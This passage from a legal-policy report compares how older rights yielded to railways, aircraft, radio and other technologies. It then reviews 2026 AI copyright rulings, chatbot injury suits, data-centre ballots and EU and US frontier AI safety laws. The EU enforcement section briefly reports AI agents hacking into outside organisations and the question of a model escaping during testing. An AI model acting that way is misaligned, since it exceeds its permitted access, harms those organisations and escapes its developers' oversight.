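This makes the model more useful for listing what people argued about than for predicting who won. Railroads in the 1850s and factories in 1910 both injured many people badly, left them with claims that were hard to prove, and seemed very useful. Yet judges chose negligence for the railroads, while legislatures chose no-fault compensation for factory workers. Gifford accepts that weighing the factors is a political choice. He attributes the shift to no-fault compensation partly to employers' fear of losing the fellow-servant rule, which has more to do with bargaining power than with injuries.

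A second explanation starts from Coase's point that the legal rule matters most when bargaining is expensive. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1967 that people create or redraw property rights once a new market or technology makes it worth the effort. His example was hunters in Labrador, who divided the forest into family territories after the fur trade made beaver valuable. If the cost of bargaining decides these disputes, a right to forbid should survive where a few parties can negotiate, but become a right to compensation or disappear where thousands would have to agree. Wahl adds that if conflicts keep multiplying, general rules such as zoning may be cheaper than settling each case. Some judges reasoned this way long before economists. In 1862 Baron Bramwell worried that injunctions might "put a stop to works of great value", and suggested making landowners accept compensation.

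Some economists argue that courts can reach efficient rules without trying to, because wasteful rules cause more disputes and litigants keep challenging them until judges give them up. But a railway facing hundreds of similar claims has more reason to fight for a favorable precedent than a farmer with one burned haystack. Wilde shows that railway companies contested the need for spark arresters in case after case until courts largely stopped requiring them.

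The economist Mancur Olson offered a political explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost ten companies 1 million each and save 10 million people 2 each. The public would gain twice what the companies lose, but each company has a reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone will write a letter to save 2. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later added that scattered groups can still win when a scandal or a campaigner such as Ralph Nader gets their attention. Established interests can also keep a technology out. *The Creation of American Common Law* describes how Virginia's ruling elite blocked interstate railroads before the Civil War, which spared the state's courts much of the pressure to change the law.

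In Horwitz's hidden-subsidy argument, it matters who decides, because judges can help an industry without having to defend any spending. Gilmore's *From Tort to Contract* summarises Horwitz's book as saying that eighteenth-century common law gave existing property interests almost absolute protection. Judges therefore had a lot of protection they could remove. If Horwitz is right, new industries should do better in court than in open legislative debate.

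One possible example is the benefit offset, a rule that let railroads pay less for the land they took. If a company took a strip worth $500 and the line raised the value of the rest of the farm by $400, the company might owe only $100. Fleck and Hanssen's *Courts, Legislatures, and Property Rule Changes* presents data they collected on how courts and legislatures each modified this rule.

But judges sometimes stated their reasons openly. In 1853 Tennessee's Supreme Court said it wanted both "the most perfect safety" for passengers and rules that would not deter people from investing in railroads. According to Davies, in *American Legal Revolutions and How They Happen*, James Ely, who wrote a history of railroads and American law, calls the supposed bias of courts and legislatures towards railroads a myth. Davies adds that Ely is open about preferring markets to regulators.

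Claeys thinks judges took much of their guidance from the law itself. In a crisis, they go back to the purpose of a legal doctrine to decide how far an old rule should reach. If so, owners should keep whatever part of a right serves its original purpose and lose the rest. John Fabian Witt makes a related argument, tracing negligence to nineteenth-century liberalism, in which making a careful person pay for an accident seemed to interfere with that person's liberty.

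Legal ideas did not always point to one result, though. Bramwell, a strong defender of individual liberty, wanted railways to pay for fires they could not have prevented. Old legal ideas also had limits. Khan (2004), in *Technological Innovations and Endogenous Changes in U.S. Legal Institutions, 1790-1920*, finds that courts could often absorb a new technology by analogy, but that the largest innovations led to more federal policy and agency regulation.

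### Locomotives and traction engines

British courts made the owners of road engines strictly liable for spark fires, while most railways were liable only if they had been negligent. In 1900 Arthur Balfour, who then led the House of Commons, called this "a curious discrepancy".

The difficulty of bargaining cannot explain the difference, because railways and road engines both passed too many farms for their owners to negotiate with each one. Usefulness is a more plausible explanation. Railway supporters in Parliament claimed that the companies had invested £1.2 billion and paid three-quarters of local taxes in some parishes. They also argued that railway companies, unlike the owners of road engines, had already compensated landowners when they bought the land. Opponents replied that many farmers were tenants who had never received any of that money, and that traffic had grown enormously since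 then.

But the Festiniog company also ran a railway, and it was strictly liable because its Act did not mention locomotives. Prussia's railways were useful too, but Prussia made them strictly liable from the start, apparently after noticing what was happening in England. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the Prussian law's main advocate, argued that it was unfair to leave neighbours with a risk that railways could reduce but not eliminate.

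The protected British companies had a clause in a private Act that their own promoters had sought, which favours the organised-interest explanation. Horwitz's explanation also gets some support, because Parliament had authorised locomotives and judges turned that into protection from fire claims. In 1899 *The Field*, a country magazine, doubted that Parliament would have agreed if it had been thinking about fires. However, judges did not protect the road engines, so they were not simply helping machines.

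### High and low flights

Landowners under flight paths were widely scattered and the airlines were few, so if organisation had decided the outcome, owners would probably have lost every case. Instead, they lost their claims against high flights but could still win money for low ones. The hidden-subsidy explanation also fits this case poorly, because the *Causby* judgment made the government pay.

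The difficulty of bargaining with every landowner is a good explanation for why owners could not block high flights. It is a weaker explanation near runways, where the owners were few and easy to find. The Hinmans and the two airlines they sued could have negotiated, but the court still refused to let the Hinmans forbid flights that did no damage.

In Claeys's explanation, which covers both kinds of flight, judges protected only as much air as an owner could use. The principle also limited airlines, which could not acquire a permanent right to a high-altitude route by using it for years.

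The principle was less decisive about remedies. In *Delta Air Corporation v. Kersey* (1942), a man had built his house before Atlanta put an airport next door. Georgia's Supreme Court held that he had to put up with the noise and dust of an authorised airport, but not necessarily with planes flying 25 to 50 feet above his property. It added that a court might refuse to stop those flights if the public could not do without the airport. So although the purpose of the old right helped to decide who had a claim, whether that claim could stop a plane depended partly on how useful aviation was.

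Claeys's account fits this pair of cases best, and bargaining cost explains them almost as well. But he developed his account largely from these cases, so we should expect it to fit them.

### Composers and performers

When an American radio station plays a record, it uses both a song and a performance, but the composer gets paid and the singer does not. Bargaining costs cannot explain the difference, because stations bought song licences from ASCAP and could have bought performance licences from a similar body, as internet radio services now do. Injury and difficulty of proof have little to do with it, and radio's usefulness cannot explain it because it was the same in both disputes. Nor did judges consistently favour the new industry, since they ruled for composers against stations several times.

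The outcomes differed because the law already protected composers, but not performers, when broadcasting began. Broadcasters therefore only had to stop Congress from passing a bill for performers. None of the explanations above gives this advantage enough weight, though Claeys's comes closest because it treats existing law as a cause.

The gap has lasted because of how well each side was organised. Performers had a strong union, but broadcasters were stronger in Congress, and performers won payment only for digital transmission, where they faced little established opposition. Performers are therefore paid when a record is streamed but not when the same record is played on FM radio, which is as clear a comparison as any in this history.

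### Drivers and car makers

Courts kept drivers under a negligence standard but expanded the liability of car makers and other manufacturers. They first let injured users sue for careless manufacture, and from the 1960s they stopped requiring proof of fault when a product left the factory defective.

Gifford's best pair is claims against drivers and claims against manufacturers. A driver's mistake happens on a public road, often in front of witnesses, while a manufacturer's mistake may have happened years earlier in a distant factory, and the victim usually cannot see how. Fault was therefore harder to prove against manufacturers, and claims against them were often large enough to justify a full lawsuit. Most claims against drivers were modest, partly because insurance policies capped what victims could collect, so arguing about fault often cost too much. This helps explain why some states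 adopted no-fault schemes and why insurers elsewhere settled by formula.

Manufacturers later regained some protection from liability. By one count, product liability suits in federal courts rose from 2,393 in 1975 to 14,145 in 1987, although another study found that filings fell during the 1980s. Companies said the cost was driving firms out of business. Courts returned to a standard close to negligence for badly designed products and inadequate warnings, and legislatures limited claims. This sequence fits Olson's account better than Horwitz's, since judges had imposed the costs and lobbying helped to reduce them.

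Gifford also built his model from this history, so a fairer test is his 2018 forecast that the law for driverless cars will come to resemble workers' compensation, which pays victims without requiring them to show who was at fault.

### The cases side by side

In this table, "losers" means whoever gave something up, including technology companies. The years run from first commercial use to the main ruling or statute, but the count starts with the first flight in 1903 for aircraft and with regular broadcasting in 1920 for radio.

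| Case | Outcome | Losers | Compensation | Deciding body | Years to settlement | War or national interest | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway fires, Britain | Owners had to prove negligence | Many farmers, unorganised until about 1900 | None without negligence | Courts | 35 | Economic growth | Partial, 1905 |
| Deodands, Britain | Abolished | Local juries, unorganised | Families could sue | Parliament | 21 | None | None |
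| Road engine fires, Britain | Engine owners paid | Scattered engine owners | Damages to farmers | Courts | About 20 | None | None |
| Railroad workers, US | Claims over colleagues' carelessness barred | Many workers, few unions | None | State courts | About 12 | Railroads popular | Yes, from 1908 |
| High flights, US | Claims abolished | Millions of owners, unorganised | None | Congress, states, courts | 23 | Interstate transport | None |
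| Low flights, US | Right to compensation | Few owners at each airport | If flights spoiled the use of land | Courts | 43 | Wartime bombers | None |
| Radio frequencies, US | Claims abolished | Several hundred stations, organised | None, but most kept a frequency | Congress | 7 | Public control of radio | Partial: auctions from 1993 |
| Composers and radio, US | Right survived | Stations, organised | Stations paid | Courts | 11 | None | Narrowed, 1941 |
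| Performers and radio, US | Claim rejected | Many musicians, unionised | None | Courts | 20 | None | Partial, 1995 |
| Piano rolls, US | Right to compensation | Few publishers, organised | Two cents a copy | Supreme Court, then Congress | About 12 | None | Fee changed, 1978 |
| Cable television, US | Right to compensation | Few studios, organised | Share of receipts | Supreme Court, then Congress | 28 | None | None |
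| Pedestrians, US | Right to the street narrowed | Nearly everyone, unorganised | None | Cities | About 30 | Road safety campaign | Slight, since 2021 |
| Car makers, US | Makers became liable | Few companies, organised | Damages to victims | Courts | About 20 | None | Partial, 1980s |
| Nuclear accidents, US | Liability capped | People near plants, unorganised | Up to the cap | Congress | 0 | Federal atomic programme | Partial, from 1966 |
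| File sharing, US | Services closed | A few start-ups | Damages to copyright owners | Courts | 2 | None | Rule narrowed, 2026 |
| Nuclear reactors, US | Orders stopped | Few utilities, organised | None | Regulators, states, buyers | 21 | Oil crisis favoured reactors | Partial, from 2024 |
| Modified crops, EU | Restricted | Seed companies, organised; farmers, scattered | None | EU and governments | About 4 | Trade dispute | Partial, 2026 |

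Many people whose protection gave way later got some of it back in another form, in five cases from a legislature after judges had ruled against them. The delay between the ruling and the new law was one year for piano rolls, eight for cable television, 45 for railway fires, 55 for performers and 66 for American railroad workers. Song publishers and film studios, who were few and well organised, recovered fastest. Farmers and workers had to organise first. The new laws usually gave people a right to a limited payment, such as £100 for a burned crop or two cents for a piano roll, but no power to stop the activity.

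This pattern could support Horwitz, because it shows judges siding with industry and elected politicians correcting them. A simpler reading is that Congress had more options than the courts. A judge in the cable case had to decide whether the old statute covered the new business, and either answer was crude, while Congress could create a fee, a formula and an exemption for small systems.

### What the comparison cannot settle

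The explanations involve at least eight factors: the four in Gifford's model, bargaining cost, the organisation of each side, the deciding body and the wording of existing law. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be 256 combinations, and the table has 17 cases. The factors also tend to occur together. Railways were useful, well organised and protected by statute, so a second railway case adds little information about which of these mattered.

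Anyone filling in the table also knows how each story ended, and can easily call farmers unorganised because they lost, or railways useful because they spread. The dates are partly a choice too. Ending the low-flight dispute with *Griggs* in 1962 rather than *Causby* in 1946 would make it 59 years long instead of 43.

The cases are also not independent. American judges cited the *Taff Vale* decision in their own spark cases and later applied the negligence standard to cars. Almost all the cases are British or American, and the different results in Prussia and France show how much that could matter. The cases were chosen partly because they became famous, and including file sharing, reactors and modified crops only partly corrects for this.

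Studying many changes to one rule would separate the causes better than adding more technologies to the table. Fleck and Hanssen do this for the benefit offset, partly because little is known about how courts and legislatures differ when they change property rules.

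## Are older rights already giving way to AI?

AI companies copy books to train their models, sell chatbots that some parents blame for a child's death, and build data centres beside people who do not want them. All three conflict with protections older than AI. By December 2026, some courts had let copyright give way to AI and others had upheld it. The right to sue over an injury had survived its first tests in the United States and was about to get stronger in Europe. Local voters had rejected data centres in nearly every ballot on them.

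### Training and fair use

To train a language model, a developer copies books, articles and web pages onto its own computers. Software then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Copyright matters because American law gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a work, and that right covers copies no human reads.

Developers rely on the fair use defence. The Copyright Act requires judges to weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Under the first factor, a use counts as "transformative" if its purpose differs from the original's. The Act does not set how much weight each factor gets. If the defence succeeds, the copyright owner cannot block the use or charge for it.

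The first American appeal court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, writes short summaries of the legal points in court opinions, called headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a competitor that answered plain-language questions with passages from the opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. In 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, revising his own earlier opinion, ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use.

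The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She saw new technology as a reason to apply the old principles, whereas campaigners for looser copyright had drawn the opposite lesson from the overflight cases. Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote. But *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court considered the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find the law. Ross could also have written its own questions from about ten million free court opinions.

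The ruling came too late to matter to Ross, which closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit. Its reach is also uncertain, because Ross's system retrieved existing passages rather than writing new ones, and Ross advertised it as a replacement for Westlaw. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders, thinks the decision should worry companies that make generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges should not have protected the headnotes at all. The decision probably matters most for AI products that compete with the works they learned from. A general chatbot has thousands of uses, so it is harder to show that it shares a purpose with any one book.

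### Books, bought and pirated

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and also bought and scanned printed books. Three authors sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on the different copies, and *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) quotes his summary. He found that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because the company only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use.

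On Alsup's reasoning, a developer can buy a second-hand novel for $5, scan it and train on it. The author earns nothing from the sale and cannot object, because copyright no longer protects the book against this use. The author still has the right not to have the book pirated, and that right proved expensive for Anthropic. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With about 482,000 books at stake, the possible damages ranged from about $360 million to more than $72 billion.

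Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. When a judge approved the deal in July 2026, authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected objections that the settlement was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The payment compensates owners for past piracy and, unlike a licence fee, gives Anthropic no permission for the future.

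Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries. He accepted that training was transformative, but thought that in many cases it would still be illegal without permission. Meta won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria did not treat the piracy as decisive. Alsup had doubted that fair use could ever excuse it, but *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes him as saying he did not need to settle the point.

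### What counts as harm to the market?

Judges disagree most about two kinds of loss. The first is the fee that an owner might have charged for training. Suppose publishers could sell training licences for $100 a book. If training is fair use, they were never entitled to the $100, so a judge who counts it as a loss has already assumed that training is not fair use. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count it for that reason. Bibas did count it in the Ross case, holding that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported. In a brief filed in October 2026, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that the market already exists. Some AI companies pay news publishers for their archives, which suggests that bargaining is practical with large owners, though less so with millions of individual writers.

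The second kind of loss is "market dilution". Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall from 10,000 copies a year to 6,000 when AI-written romances flood the shops, though none of them copies hers. If a human author had taken those sales, the loss would not count against that author, even if the author had learned from her books. Alsup applied the same reasoning to AI, comparing the authors' complaint to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria disagreed because a model can produce competing works on a scale that no writer could match.

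The next major test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein has about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. By mid-November he had not ruled, but he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) sorts these briefs by side. Publishers, record companies and the writers' and actors' unions support the plaintiffs, while technology trade groups and library associations support the defendants.

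One of the briefs came from Authors Alliance, which worries that the dilution argument would harm writers who borrow from earlier work. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the group's warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." Courts did reuse the piano-roll ruling for computer chips, which gives the warning some support. But the objection would apply to almost any adjustment of fair use for AI, including one that favoured developers.

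Copyright owners are still filing AI suits, including eight in November 2026 alone, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

### Training in Europe and Britain

The European Union passed a law on this kind of copying in 2019, before chatbots were common. Article 4 of its copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the owner must reserve the right in a machine-readable form. Research organisations can mine works even if the owner objects.

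An owner therefore keeps the power to refuse and any payment only by adding the right notice. This suits a large publisher better than a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's websites. In November 2025 a Munich court found a limit to the exception when it ruled for GEMA, the German songwriters' society, against OpenAI over nine songs. It held that a model that had memorised the lyrics contained copies of them, which the exception did not cover.

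The High Court in London, by contrast, ruled in November 2025 that an image generator was not a copy of the pictures it was trained on. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which trained the generator on pictures from Getty's collection. During the trial Getty dropped its main claim about training, because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the remaining copyright claim, that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", because the model's weights had never stored Getty's images. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about piano rolls. British copyright law still forbids unlicensed commercial training in Britain, but under this ruling a developer can train a model elsewhere and bring it in. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question.

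In 2024 the British government proposed an exception much like the European one. Musicians and writers campaigned against it, and in March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option. None of these places has adopted a compulsory licence, but a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed one in December 2025. It would let developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained and require them to pay royalties into a common fund.

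### Is a chatbot a product?

Liability for injuries depends largely on whether the law treats a chatbot as a product. A company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable, whereas a company that provides a service or publishes information is usually liable only for negligence, if at all. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard a case brought by readers of a mushroom encyclopedia who had eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, but suggested that software that failed to work as designed might be one.

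The first important chatbot ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, who lived in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with characters on the company's app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expression. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. No appeal court reviewed the ruling.

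In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use. Nineteenth-century employers and railroads also defended themselves by pointing to the victim's own conduct. The evidence is very different now, because a chatbot keeps a transcript, whereas a farmer could seldom prove which railroad engine had burned his field. For families like the Raines, the harder question is whether the conversation caused the death.

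The Garcia ruling's distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply to bad advice. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They say ChatGPT helped her reduce her medication from 400 milligrams a day to nothing (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). No court has tested the allegation. The mushroom case would protect the publisher of a book containing the same schedule. Her parents can reply that a book's schedule is not written for one particular reader, and they argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

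On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The same week Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Bills to limit or extend liability

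So far the older protection has survived, mostly in rulings by trial judges. Legislators could still narrow it, as Congress did for nuclear accidents. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish details of how the system works and was tested, and would remain liable for recklessness. The professional would still owe clients reasonable care. A patient harmed by an AI error that no careful doctor could have caught might therefore have nobody to sue.

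The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would do nearly the reverse. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. Since January 2026, a narrower California law has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

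The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software, so a developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. The directive also removes a €500 threshold for property claims and no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability.

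The rules on evidence may matter more. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claim is likely to be right but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Either rule would have helped the victims of railway fires, who could not make a company test its own equipment.

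The directive has gaps. It covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Manufacturers can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Information is also not a product, according to the preamble. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, courts would have to decide whether it counts as software or as information. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove negligence by AI companies but abandoned it in 2025.

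### Towns that refuse data centres

American towns and counties have long used zoning to control what people can build, and residents can often put such questions on a ballot. By CNBC's count, voters in 10 states decided 41 measures about data centres on 3 November 2026. The industry lost nearly all of them, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

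Here voters have restricted the technology, as European governments did with modified crops. But measures reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the result does not show how most towns would vote. A developer refused by one town can also go to the next county, so a refusal more often changes where a data centre is built than whether it is built, unless many towns refuse at once.

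A town's refusal may not be final either. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, in Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Within weeks the township settled and let the project go ahead, in return for about $14 million towards fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes.

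A 2025 West Virginia law exempts certain large data centres from county and city rules on zoning, noise and lighting, and gives the host county a share of the property tax. Congress could do something similar nationally, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 offers a precedent. Under that Act, towns can still decide where mobile phone masts go, but they cannot reject one over the health effects of its radio signals if the signals meet federal limits. President Trump's July 2025 order on data centres sped up federal permits and offered federal land, where local zoning generally does not apply, but it left towns' control over private land intact.

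## What safety rules bind AI developers in late 2026, and have they been weakened?

Copyright, product liability and zoning laws are older than chatbots, but since 2024 legislators have also written safety rules specifically for AI. The European Union has the broadest AI safety rules in force. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, though only California's has taken effect. Congress has neither passed a frontier safety law nor banned state ones.

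Legislators have postponed or cut back several rules on everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. They have weakened their rules for frontier developers less, but most of those rules only require companies to publish plans, assess risks and report incidents.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and another for AI systems with particular uses.

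Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

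The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, order changes and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into computer systems. In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in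 extreme cases the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce risks that come from developing them. The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in the coupler case of 1904 and followed the law's purpose.

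Staffing may limit enforcement too. Before the new powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the news service Agence Europe. If the safety staff has not grown, the office has little more than one safety official for each company it wrote to in August.

### The digital omnibus

The AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls part of a medical device. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers, banks and others that use them have lighter duties. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

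Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards that explained how to comply, but Europe's standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and a second one that August, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). Many governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of changes called the digital omnibus.

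The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The Commission had wanted the start dates to depend on when standards were ready, but Parliament and the national governments insisted on fixed dates. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards.

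The delay also enlarges an exemption. A system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment program in November 2027 can keep selling the same version indefinitely without complying, while a rival that launches in January 2028 must comply at once. Frequent updates may bring much AI software under the rules anyway. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they have not changed.

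The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so an AI feature that only improves a product's convenience or performance does not count as high-risk. It moved machinery out of the main regime, although the Commission must add comparable requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. It gave companies whose systems already generated images, video or text four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the output.

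Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Legislators have weakened that duty, and companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a private guide to the changes, overlooks this when it claims that legislators rolled back nothing already in force.

Other parts of the omnibus strengthened the Act. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to make such material and those without reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The fine for breaking any of the Act's bans is up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The AI Office also gained powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to the European Union's text,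 the office can inspect the company's premises and fine the company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply.

The European Parliament says in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), that it kept the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic, because the demands on high-risk systems were excessive and legislators only postponed them. On both accounts, most of the high-risk duties remain in the law, but people who apply for jobs or loans must wait at least 16 months longer for their protection.

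### State laws on frontier models

California legislators passed the first American bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, be able to shut a model down, and hire independent auditors every year. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

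A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Developers of frontier models must publish a safety report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents (normally within 15 days), and protect employees who report dangers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models, but it requires large developers to follow their own plans. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026.

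New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite dropped the ban on release and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

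Illinois enacted the third law in July 2026. It passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Its duties are close to those in the other two states, except that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step further. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the fines match New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety plan begin a year later.

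The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. But the standard is weak because the penalties are small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue might pay $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois, about 80 minutes of revenue. The maximum fine for the same company in Europe would be 200 times as much.

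Illinois revived the yearly audit, which Newsom had rejected, but no state has adopted SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

### Colorado's first law never took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risks. Companies that developed or used AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. Companies using these systems also had to assess the systems' effects. The attorney general could seek up to $20,000 for each violation.

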